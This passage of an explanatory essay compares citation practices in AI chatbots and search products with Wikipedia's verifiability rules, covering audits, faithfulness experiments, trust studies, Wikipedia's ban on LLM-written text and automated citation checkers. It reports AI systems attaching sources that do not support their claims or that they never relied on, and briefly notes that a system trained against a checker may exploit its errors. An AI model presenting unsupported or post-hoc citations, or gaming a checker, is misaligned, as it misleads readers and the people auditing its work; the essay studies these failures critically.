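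Precise citations didn't always make an answer useful. When Liu and colleagues asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences from pages about biological evolution. The pages supported those sentences, even though they didn't answer the question. Of the four products, those with more precise citations got lower helpfulness ratings, though four is too few to establish a general rule.

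*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) tested nine systems on 303 questions. About half were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and the rest came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. This time a language model, GPT-5, judged whether each source supported each statement. Citation accuracy, roughly what Liu and colleagues call precision, was 79% for GPT-5's deep research mode, 72% for YouChat's, 62% for Microsoft Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode and 58% for Perplexity's deep research mode. For Gemini's deep research mode, the paper gives 50% in one place and 40% in another. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31%. When a listed source did support a statement, the ordinary search products often cited a different one.

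These figures don't show whether citations got better or worse after 2023, because the questions and the judges were different. The automatic judge's verdicts correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 on 100 examples). The paper also reports that 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's research reports weren't supported by any listed source, yet 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate. These two figures can hardly both be right unless nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant to the question.

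Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, separated the different failures more clearly. Their team at the accounting firm PwC had 14 models write research reports on a set of 130 questions. Software checked whether each link opened, and a language model judged whether the page was on the same subject as the claim and whether it supported the claim's specific facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

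- 94 to 100% of links worked
- 81 to 96% of pages were relevant
- 39 to 77% of pages supported the claim.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best on support and GPT-5 Mini did worst. Onweller and colleagues call their last measure "factual accuracy", but it measures support, because a true claim fails if the cited page doesn't contain the information. In their audit, missing support was much more common than dead links or off-topic pages.

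They also varied the maximum number of tool calls, mostly searches and page visits, that two models could make before writing. More research went with less support:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

On average, support for cited claims fell by 42 percentage points as the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, while at least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models confuse sources after reading too many.

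That is plausible, but the way they matched claims to citations could explain part of the drop. When sentences had no citation of their own, the software assigned them the next one in the text. If models cite less often in longer reports, more sentences will be matched to a page that was never meant to support them. Such a page would usually be relevant but lack the specific facts, which is the pattern in the results. The judge also tested each page separately, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail twice even if the pages together fully supported it.

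The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it or didn't contain it, or if the judge was unsure. Failing a claim because the page didn't contain it is fair if the judge saw the whole page. For the relevance check, the software cut pages off after 5,000 characters, often less than a full news article. The paper doesn't say whether the support check used the same limit. If it did, claims with support further down the page would have failed. Most of these choices would make the models look worse, so the true rates of support may be somewhat higher.

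Amani and colleagues also found that the page cited directly after a claim supported 30 to 46% of claims, and that pages cited elsewhere in the same answer supported many of the others. A citation can also point to the right book but the wrong chapter. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, did this when it cited the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's book for one of his concepts. A reader with the book could find the right chapter, but one who checked only the cited chapter would conclude that the claim had no support.

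None of these audits covers a model released after May 2026, so the rates may be out of date for systems in use at the end of the year.

### Supporting pages that the system didn't rely on

Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the cited page both supports the statement and influenced it. The audits above test only for support.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents, for unfaithful citations. The model first answered a question using five documents. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it without context to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the phrase and cited the altered document for it, it was probably matching words rather than reporting where the information came from.

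When the phrase was added to a random document, the model cited that document only 12% of the time. It cited the altered document 57% of the time when the document was relevant to the question and hadn't been cited before. The paper's abstract overstates this result by concluding that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often one model cited the altered document in one version of the test, not the share of its ordinary citations that it added after the fact. The low rate for random documents also suggests that the model's citations depended on more than matching words. Still, the experiment shows that the model could cite a document on weak grounds.

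*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers change a fact in the documents and see whether the answer changes too. In the German example, they would replace "Berlin" with "Hamburg" throughout the retrieved pages, including their titles, and ask for the capital again. The system used the pages if it answers "Hamburg", but relied on its parametric knowledge if it still answers "Berlin", whatever it cites. The researchers discard cases where the answer contains both values or neither, or where the question itself contains the value.

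This test is also imperfect, because a system might reject a page that calls Hamburg Germany's capital after reading it and detecting the error, yet still rely on pages that look sound. A person who wants to know the capital is also better off with the answer "Berlin". Under the truth standard, a system that sometimes contradicts its sources could be preferable to one that repeats their errors.

Faithfulness matters more when somebody needs to trace an error. Suppose a journal retracts a medical study and a developer searches for every answer that cited it. If citations are unfaithful, the developer will find some answers that never depended on the study and miss others that depended on it but cited something else.

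Training a system to give correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examined three search agents trained with rewards for answers that software could verify as correct. On four sets of questions, it compared how often each agent and the model it was built from cited sources after the fact. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In the other, the agent did about 3 percentage points worse. This isn't surprising, because nothing in the training rewarded an agent for citing the passage it had used.

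### Wikipedia's own backlog

Wikipedia also falls well short of full citation. Baigutanova, Sáez Trumper and colleagues report that in September 2025 more than 550,000 English Wikipedia articles, roughly one in thirteen, had at least one "citation needed" tag. The tags mark only the gaps that an editor has noticed, and they don't show how often existing citations fail to support the text, which is what most of the AI audits measure.

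About 57% of sentences in English Wikipedia's "featured articles", which editors choose as models, have a citation. In the German edition the figure is only 23%, partly because German articles often list their sources at the end. Wikipedia's rules allow many of these gaps, but Liu and colleagues were stricter and expected a source even for "The Pope is Catholic". More than two-fifths of the sentences in English featured articles would fail their standard, so the AI products' average recall of 51.5% looks less poor by comparison. But Wikipedia editors can tag a sentence to warn readers that it lacks a source, while AI answers usually present unsupported sentences in the same way as the rest.

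The problem is much worse when people paste AI-written text into Wikipedia. Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches students and others to edit the encyclopedia, ran new articles from its programmes through Pangram, which detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 articles created since 2022, according to hapticpaper's summary of the results, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). Staff then compared the flagged articles with their sources.

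Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that few of the flagged articles cited invented sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited real, relevant-looking sources that didn't contain the information attributed to them. In most flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Staff moved some articles back to draft pages, cut others down to a few sentences and recommended deleting some of the rest. They probably spent far more time on this than the original editors spent on the articles.

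These figures can't show how often AI-written articles fail in general, because the sample contains only text that Pangram flagged and the published figures don't include a similar check of unflagged articles. Detectors also make mistakes. Wiki Education says in its mid-year update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), that it treats a flag as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. But staff confirmed the failures by reading the sources, so they are real whoever wrote the text.

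### Whether claims with sources are truer

As Wiki Education points out, a failed citation doesn't show whether the claim is true. The system may have attached the wrong link to a true claim. To find out whether supported claims are true more often than unsupported ones, researchers have to measure support and truth separately.

Amani and colleagues checked whether web sources supported chatbots' claims in real conversations. They collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who obtained their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them. For answers that used web search, software split the text into claims and looked for support first on the page cited directly after each claim, then on other pages cited in the answer, and then on pages that the search had returned but the answer hadn't cited. If none of these pages supported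 a claim, the researchers called it ungrounded and assumed that it probably came from what the model had learned in training. At least 15 to 20% of claims were ungrounded.

A language model with access to web search then rated how factual the claims were on a five-point scale. These were the average scores:

| Where the claim had support | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
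| Page cited directly after it | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| Another page cited in the answer | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| A search result that the answer didn't cite | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
| None found | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

Ungrounded claims scored lowest for all four chatbots, although the sample for Claude was too small to rule out chance. The scores are not percentages of true claims, and they don't show which chatbot was most accurate, because each chatbot's users asked different questions.

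Claims with uncited support scored almost as well as claims with cited support. ChatGPT's averages were 3.33 for uncited support and 3.47 for cited support, with overlapping margins of error. Whether a source exists therefore seems to matter more than whether the reader gets a link to it. This fits the distinction in Wikipedia's policy between "attributable" and "attributed", although a reader still needs the link to check the claim.

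The difference in accuracy between grounded and ungrounded claims doesn't prove that sources make claims truer, because well-known facts are both easier for a model to get right and easier to find online. The rating method may also exaggerate the difference. A judge that searches the web to check claims will find evidence more easily for those that a web page already supports. If little has been written online about a true claim, it could both lack a source and get a low score.

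Amani and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of search. They sent the same 1,000 prompts to a newer model from each company and let each model decide when to search. GPT-5.3 searched on 140 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. A language model scored each whole answer for factuality, again out of five.

Answers written without a search scored higher than answers written with one. GPT-5.3, for example, averaged 3.97 when it chose not to search and 3.50 when it did. But the models mostly searched when the questions were harder or concerned recent events, so this gap doesn't show that searching harmed the answers. For a fairer comparison, the researchers reran the prompts that had led a model to search, this time with search turned off. On these prompts, GPT-5.3 scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without it, Grok 4.3 scored 3.81 with and 3.30 without,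 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 3.13 with and 2.50 without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41).

Search therefore seems to have helped three of the four models. The small drop for Claude is hard to interpret because the factuality scores are unreliable. When three people rated the factuality of 30 answers, their agreement was hardly better than chance by a standard measure, and the automatic judge came within one point of their median score only two-thirds of the time. Agreement was much higher on whether citations supported their claims, with the judge matching the majority of human raters 93% of the time. The larger gains in factuality are probably real, but a difference of 0.12 on this scale may not mean much.

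### Quoting Wikipedia from memory

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model becomes more truthful if it learns to quote a good source, even without searching. They used Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. The model wrote several answers to each question, and software measured how much of each answer matched Wikipedia word for word, in stretches of at least 25 characters. They then trained the model to prefer answers with more matching text, without rewarding it for being correct.

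The model was asked who had won the most Most Valuable Player awards in American professional basketball. Before this training, it named LeBron James with "4 championships", followed by Bill Russell with five awards. Afterwards, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six. On TruthfulQA, the set of trick questions that DeepMind had used to test GopherCite, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. The model also avoided answering slightly more often, but that can't explain the gain, because evasive answers don't count as informative.

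GopherCite's quotations had barely changed the same combined score. One likely reason for the difference is that GopherCite could quote any page that Google found, whereas Zhang and colleagues rewarded only text from Wikipedia. The two experiments used different models and judges, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. The gain Zhang and colleagues found was also modest, and matching text doesn't guarantee truth, since a model can join accurate phrases into a false sentence.

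### How much better support could improve accuracy

A simple calculation shows how much accuracy might improve if more claims had support. Let s be the share of claims with support, a the share of supported claims that are right, and b the share of unsupported claims that are right. Overall accuracy is then

s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose citations support 60% of claims, and 95% of the supported claims and 70% of the unsupported ones are correct. These numbers are only an illustration, because the five-point scores above don't translate into percentages. Overall accuracy is then 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 85%. If citations supported 90% of claims and the other two rates stayed the same, accuracy would rise to 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 92.5%, and errors would fall from 15 to 7.5 per 100 claims.

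Whether the other two rates would stay the same depends on how the developer increases support. If the system researches its weak claims and corrects the wrong ones, accuracy could rise about as much as the formula predicts. But suppose it leaves its 100 claims unchanged and just finds pages to cite for 30 of the 40 that lacked support. The share of claims with support rises to 90%, but overall accuracy stays at 85%. If 21 of the 30 newly cited claims are right, the accuracy of the supported claims falls from 95% to about 87%.

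The developer could instead have the system delete every unsupported claim, as a strict sourcing standard would require. Of the 60 claims left, 57 would be true and 3 false, so accuracy would rise to 95%. But the answers would lose 28 true claims along with the 12 false ones.

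## Who checks the citations

Before anyone can delete or repair an unsupported claim, someone has to open the source and notice the problem. On Wikipedia, volunteers do this and can act on what they find. Someone reading an AI answer usually has to check it alone.

### How Wikipedia's volunteers enforce the rule

Everyone who opens a Wikipedia article sees the same text, and a public history shows which account made each change. An editor who finds that a source doesn't support a sentence can tag, rewrite or remove the sentence, or raise the problem on the article's discussion page. Any correction reaches every later reader. If another editor objects, the argument stays on the discussion page, where someone can take it up again years later.

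The history also helps editors who find one bad citation to find others. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group founded in 2023, publishes a guide to finding and repairing AI-written passages. 林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that the guide advises editors to compare suspicious sentences with their sources, then look at the article's first version and the same person's other recent additions. The tool WikiBlame helps them find who added a passage.

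One of the project's examples is an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. Its AI-written paragraphs cited real German and French sources, but the sources were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature. Most readers of the English article probably couldn't have discovered this, but one editor who reads French can correct the article for everyone.

Because Wikipedia's references are public, outsiders can help check them too. The French news outlet Next compiled a list of about 20,000 French-language news sites it had identified as largely AI-generated. According to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of these sites. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the same search on all of ChatGPT's answers.

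Wikipedia's volunteers choose what to work on, so enforcement is uneven and an error in an obscure article can last for years. But a chatbot normally writes each answer for one person, in a private conversation. If that person finds a bad citation, they can complain to the chatbot or press a feedback button. The next person to ask the question gets a newly written answer, which may contain the same mistake, and sees no record of the complaint.

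### How often readers open a source

Few of Wikipedia's readers check its citations. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, 2020) recorded every click from English Wikipedia articles to their cited references for a month. Only 0.29% of page views led to a click, with a rate of 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on phones. Readers clicked citations more often on short and low-quality pages, which suggests that many were looking for information the article lacked rather than checking what it said.

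Because Wikipedia has so many readers, these rare clicks still add up to more than 14 million a month, according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on how people read the encyclopedia. If each view of an article has a 0.29% chance of leading to a click, the chance that at least one of n views does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0029)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 views, the chance that at least one reader clicks on a reference is about 95%. That reader might click on a different reference from the faulty one, or might not report the problem. Still, someone can eventually check an article's references even if very few readers do.

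People seem to look at sources more often when they use chatbots, at least in studies. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which ChatGPT's users were the most active, hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking them about 12% of the time. Participants were about as satisfied with systems whose references were less accurate, such as Qwen, and often agreed with an answer without looking at its references.

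In everyday use, the rate may be much lower. In 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that 900 American adults, over a month of browsing, clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that summaries on search pages could reduce clicks even before AI wrote them.

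Only the user who asked sees each AI answer, so even at a 12% click rate, which is much higher than Wikipedia's, nobody opens the sources for about seven answers in eight. Wikipedia can tolerate a far lower rate because its readers all see the same text and its editors do most of the checking.

The amount of work also discourages readers. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) tested three products with about 600 prompts each and found an average of 7 citations per answer from ChatGPT, 12 from Google's AI Overviews and 16 from Perplexity. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators took 73 seconds per conversational answer. If each citation took that long, checking 16 would take about 20 minutes, probably longer than many people would have spent looking up the answer themselves.

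### What unopened citations do to trust

Citations can affect what readers believe even if nobody opens them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and asked each to put ten of their own questions to a chatbot. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences if necessary. Depending on their group, participants saw no citations, one citation or five.

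Software added the citations after the answers were finished. It searched Google for pages related to each answer and attached the top results as numbered links. For some participants, it replaced these with links chosen at random from other people's questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about cooking. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so some participants must have noticed that something was wrong. Still, the abstract reports that even random citations raised trust compared with having none.

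Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. The researchers counted moving the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the web address, as a check. Participants didn't have to read the page, so the share of answers that anyone compared with a source was probably well below 10%.

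Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. They may have checked those answers because they already doubted them, so this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust. Ding and colleagues had predicted the pattern from a theory that treats trust as a willingness to stop monitoring someone.

The result for random citations is also less clear than the abstract suggests. When participants had checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Random citations therefore seem to have raised ratings only when participants didn't check them. The comparison between zero, one and five citations also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten, which makes the findings look more certain than they are.

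Participants in this experiment only said how much they trusted an answer. How people use an answer matters more, and the evidence on that is somewhat more favourable to the sourcing standard. In a preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. An AI-written case for a claim may be a poor substitute for a source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) cites another experiment in which people were more likely to accept false claims when a language model supplied the evidence.

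Changing people's attitude to a system doesn't necessarily change what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but they relied on its answers about as much. They were short of time, and several edited the model's text only a little. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in behaviour.

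Products could at least make checking quicker. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed interviewees designs in which clicking on a citation opened a panel with excerpts from the cited page. A reader could then judge whether the page supports the claim without leaving the answer, although an excerpt can omit a sentence that changes its meaning.

### English Wikipedia's ban on AI-written text

Wikipedia has a limited number of people who check sources, and by 2025 AI-written text was taking up a good deal of their time. Deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion. In August 2025, English Wikipedia began letting administrators skip the discussion for articles that were obviously machine-generated and that no person had reviewed (heise, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*). Under a guideline adopted on 24 November and quoted by Willison (2025), editors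 were not to use language models to create new articles from scratch, but the guideline didn't cover additions to existing articles.

The broader ban followed on 20 March 2026. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content", on the grounds that text from these models often violates several core content policies. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other editions of Wikipedia, under separate rules. Within a week, editors narrowed the first exception from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", the wording reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

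The guideline limits copyediting because a model can change a sentence's meaning so that its source no longer supports it. If a writer asks only for smoother prose, the model could change "may reduce" to "reduces" and leave the footnote in place.

Reports differ on the vote count. Maiberg gives it as 40 to 2 in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, which was among the first reports. Others give 44 to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, says only that more than 40 editors took part and that support was overwhelming. The margin was very large on any count, but 40-odd people are a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's editors.

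The proposal came from Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup. 404 Media quotes the complaint that more and more administrative reports concerned language models and that "editors were being overwhelmed". Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited other pages. Lebleu told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than even a human editor using a language model.

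Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Signs of that effort also used to help other editors judge a contribution. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), the organization's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, explains that editors decided how far to trust a newcomer partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. AI produces plausible text so easily that these signs no longer mean much. Editors who could once have skimmed a well-written addition now have to open its sources.

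The ban is good evidence that a verifiability rule becomes laborious to enforce when people can produce text much faster than others can check it. In June 2026 Jimmy Wales also objected to the models' accuracy, saying that newer models invent things less often but that the problem is still "very, very bad" (Kitson 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

But the ban doesn't show that AI-written text can't meet a verifiability rule, because it covers perfectly sourced paragraphs as well as badly sourced ones. The text that overwhelmed editors came from people and agents who submitted it without adequate checks, and a system that checked every citation before submission might do much better. Some supporters also had reasons beyond sourcing. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that Wikipedians cared that humans write their content.

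Editors also need the verifiability rule to enforce the ban, because they often can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. The guideline says that some people write like language models, and that style alone isn't enough to justify sanctions. It recommends checking whether the text complies with the core content policies. Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide cites research in which heavy users of language models correctly identified AI-written articles about 90% of the time. If most of the articles they inspect are written by people, a 10% error rate would lead to many false accusations. Editors can avoid arguing about who wrote a passage by checking its source, as Wunsch does with his students.

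### Software that checks citations

Software can read sources much faster than volunteers. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes SIDE, a system built to find weak citations on Wikipedia and suggest better ones. Most of the team worked at Meta.

SIDE first turns a claim and its surrounding text into search queries and looks for candidate sources in a collection of 134 million web pages. It then divides the existing source and each candidate into short passages. A neural network gives every passage a score for how well it supports the claim, and a document's score is the score of its best passage:

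score(claim, document) = max over passages p of f(claim, p).

SIDE recommends a candidate if it scores higher than the existing source. The network learned to score passages by training on millions of existing Wikipedia citations to rank the source that editors had chosen above other pages. Some of those citations were bad, but Petroni and colleagues found that enough were good for the system to learn from.

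SIDE's developers tested whether its low scores matched editors' own "failed verification" tags, using a mix of tagged citations and citations from featured articles. At a threshold where SIDE caught only 15% of the tagged citations, about 90% of its flags were correct. However, a crude rule based only on how specific the web address was also did surprisingly well, because many tagged citations pointed to something like a newspaper's home page. AI systems more often cite a specific, relevant page that lacks the stated fact, which is harder to detect.

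Petroni and colleagues then showed people Wikipedia's citation and SIDE's suggestion without saying which was which. For the 10% of citations that SIDE scored as most doubtful, paid crowd workers preferred SIDE's suggestion 70% of the time. But the workers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance. On whether a source contained enough evidence, their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

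When 136 citations for which the workers had found no evidence were checked again, the source really contained none in 41% of cases, but it fully supported the claim in 30%. In nearly half of the fully supported cases, the evidence was spread over several passages, which a score based on the single best passage will tend to miss.

Wikipedia's own users also tried SIDE. Among the most doubtful tenth of claims, they chose SIDE's first suggestion 26% of the time and the existing citation 16% of the time, a difference the paper reports as over 60% more preferences for SIDE. They rejected both in about 39% of cases. The test collected only 106 judgements from 43 people, so the size of SIDE's advantage is quite uncertain. SIDE seems more useful for showing editors where to look than for replacing their judgement.

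Later systems use much larger models to judge whether a source supports a claim. In *AttributionBench* (2024), Li and colleagues found that even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only about 80% on a measure that combines precision and recall for supported and unsupported claims, though later models could score higher. Amani and colleagues' more recent judge agreed with the majority of human raters 93% of the time. But that figure comes from one set of answers, and a checker can do well on one set and badly on another.

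Tianyu Ding (not the Ding of the trust experiment) and two colleagues at Amazon tested this in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026). They compared eight automatic scorers with human judgements of support, using AUROC, the chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported sentence above a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect scorer gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. The table gives results for five of the scorers on two of the datasets.

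| Scorer | Short answers (AttributedQA) | Long answers (LFQA) |
|---|---|---|
| General entailment model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Entailment model trained on fact-checking data | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| MiniCheck, built to check support | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Simple word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The general entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on short answers but hardly better than guessing on LFQA's long ones. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because the same model was the best scorer on another set of long answers. No scorer stayed close to the best on every dataset. Choosing the scorer with the best average on the other datasets lost 0.17 on average compared with the best choice for each new dataset, while using MiniCheck everywhere lost only 0.04. On questions written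 by experts, where automatic checking would be especially useful, even the best scorer reached only 0.62.

Using a large language model to judge whether a source supports a claim avoided the worst failures, but it cost about 100 times as much and could produce different verdicts on the same claim. The Amazon team also compared two such models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on 160 examples. The models' verdicts agreed with each other much more than with people's. A developer who uses one model to check another's verdicts could therefore mistake a shared error for confirmation.

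### Checking the checker

People can estimate a checker's error rates by judging a random sample of claims themselves. Let p be the true share of claims without support, h the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, and f the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. The checker will flag a share

q = p × h + (1 − p) × f

of all claims, so p = (q − f) / (h − f). Suppose it catches 90% of unsupported claims, wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, and flags 18% of claims altogether. The true rate of missing support is then (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10%, and half of the flags are wrong.

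The correction works only if the error rates apply to the answers in question. If the checker wrongly flags 15% of supported claims in long answers instead of 10%, the same 18% flag rate implies a true rate of unsupported claims of 4%. The Amazon results suggest that such differences are common, so an auditor should take the human-judged sample from the same product and the same kind of question. If a developer has trained a system to satisfy a particular checker, the auditor should also use a different one, because the system may have learned to exploit that checker's mistakes.

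According to 林, a Wikipedia editor has made an AI checker that looks for citations that don't match their claims. Lebleu says that it still makes mistakes, but volunteers use it to decide which sources to read, and they make the final decision. This seems a reasonable division of labour. A chatbot could run a similar check before it shows an answer, but no volunteer would catch the checker's errors.

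### What outside auditors could do

Outside auditors can't read everything a chatbot writes, but they can estimate how often its citations fail from a random sample of a few hundred claims. The hard part is getting the right sample. One option is for auditors to write their own questions. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which looked for AI-generated sources in the answers of AI search engines, collected 2,848 responses by putting 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to four search engines. Responses with citations had nine on average, which gives auditors roughly 25,000 citations to sample from.

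This method needs no permission from the companies, but the auditors' questions may not resemble what people actually ask. The same question can also produce different results. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites Hu and colleagues, who found a 33% inconsistency rate in whether Google shows an AI Overview for a given query. Auditors therefore need to repeat queries on different days and save each answer with the pages it cites.

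Conversations donated by users, like those Amani and colleagues studied, contain real questions, but people who volunteer their chat histories may not be typical. The best sample would come from a company's own records, with an independent auditor choosing the answers at random and the company removing personal details. The company would have to agree to this or be required to, and it shouldn't know which answers the auditor will pick.

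Auditors also have to check that sources support the text, not just that they exist. After ChatGPT appeared, Wiki Education spot-checked new editors' work mainly to make sure their sources were real, according to its review of 2025. Most of the AI-flagged articles it later examined cited real sources that didn't support the text, so they would have passed that check.

A random sample can miss rare failures. If a system misrepresents its source in one claim out of every 1,000, a sample of 100 claims has about a 90% chance of containing no such errors. For subjects such as medicine, where one bad answer can do serious harm, auditors would need to take larger samples and deliberately search for errors.

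An audit also can't repair the answers that people have already received. A Wikipedia editor who removes an unsupported sentence improves the article for its next reader, but when an auditor finds one in a chatbot's answer, the person who asked will probably never hear about it. The finding helps later users only if the developer fixes the cause, or if people see the published failure rate and choose a better system.

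## Who decides which sources count

An auditor can confirm that a page supports a claim without checking whether the page is reliable, so a sourcing standard also needs someone to decide which pages count. People who disagree about whether vaccines cause autism will probably disagree about that decision too, and they then end up arguing about publishers instead of vaccines. Wikipedia's editors argue about sources in public and keep a record. Search companies and developers choose the sources for AI answers, and users see little of how they do it.

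### How Wikipedia grades a source

Anyone who doubts a source can raise it on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, a public page where editors discuss whether the source meets the site's guideline. Jimmy Wales told Renée DiResta on a Lawfare podcast that editors also look at what a publisher does after getting something wrong, "because everybody does".

The same publishers came up again and again, so in 2018 editors began to collect the results in Wikipedia's list of perennial sources, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. It sorts them roughly as follows:

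| Grade | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it | *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, Al Jazeera |
| Marginally reliable | They disagree about it, or its use depends on the case | *National Review*, Salon, *China Daily* |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person | The Federalist, Daily Kos, Amazon customer reviews |
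| Deprecated | They should almost never cite it, except for uncontroversial statements about itself | *Daily Mail*, *The Epoch Times*, Occupy Democrats, RT |
| Blacklisted | Software blocks links to it | Natural News, Infowars |

Blacklisting on Wikipedia is separate from deprecation. According to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources, blacklisting mostly deals with spam, and an editor who tries to add a blacklisted link gets an error message. Some sites, including Breitbart News, are both deprecated and blacklisted.

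Wikipedia's list of perennial sources is an information page, not a policy. It covers only sources that editors have discussed repeatedly, so a good local newspaper may never appear on it. According to the page, each source's grade summarises earlier discussions, and editors in doubt should read those instead of relying on the grade.

The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, was the first source that Wikipedia editors deprecated, which they do through a formal discussion called a request for comment. Supporters of deprecation cited the paper's reputation for "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Opponents replied that it was reliable on some subjects and may have been more reliable in the past. The supporters prevailed in February 2017. Editors may still cite the *Mail* when the paper itself is the subject, but they can't use its coverage to show that a topic deserves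 an article.

People can still add citations to a deprecated source. In 2021, according to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources, software could warn registered editors who did so and automatically undo such edits by people without accounts. Editors confirmed the decision on the *Mail* in 2018 and deprecated its sister paper, *The Mail on Sunday*, in 2020.

*The Times* suggested in an editorial that Wikipedia editors disliked the *Mail*'s opinions more than its errors. This is hard to refute from the archive, because editors who object to a paper's politics will rarely give that as their reason. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors also consider a source's reputation, so they can ban a newspaper without measuring how often it is wrong.

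A grade can apply to only part of what a publisher produces. In 2010 editors judged Fox News biased but generally reliable. In 2020 they withdrew that rating for its coverage of science and politics, partly because Fox had played down the COVID-19 pandemic, and by June 2024 they rated this coverage generally unreliable. The downgrade does not apply to local Fox stations. The technology site CNET has different grades for different periods because it began publishing error-filled AI-generated articles in late 2022. In 2024, after a two-month discussion with 120 participants, editors downgraded the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, to generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but kept its good rating on most other subjects.

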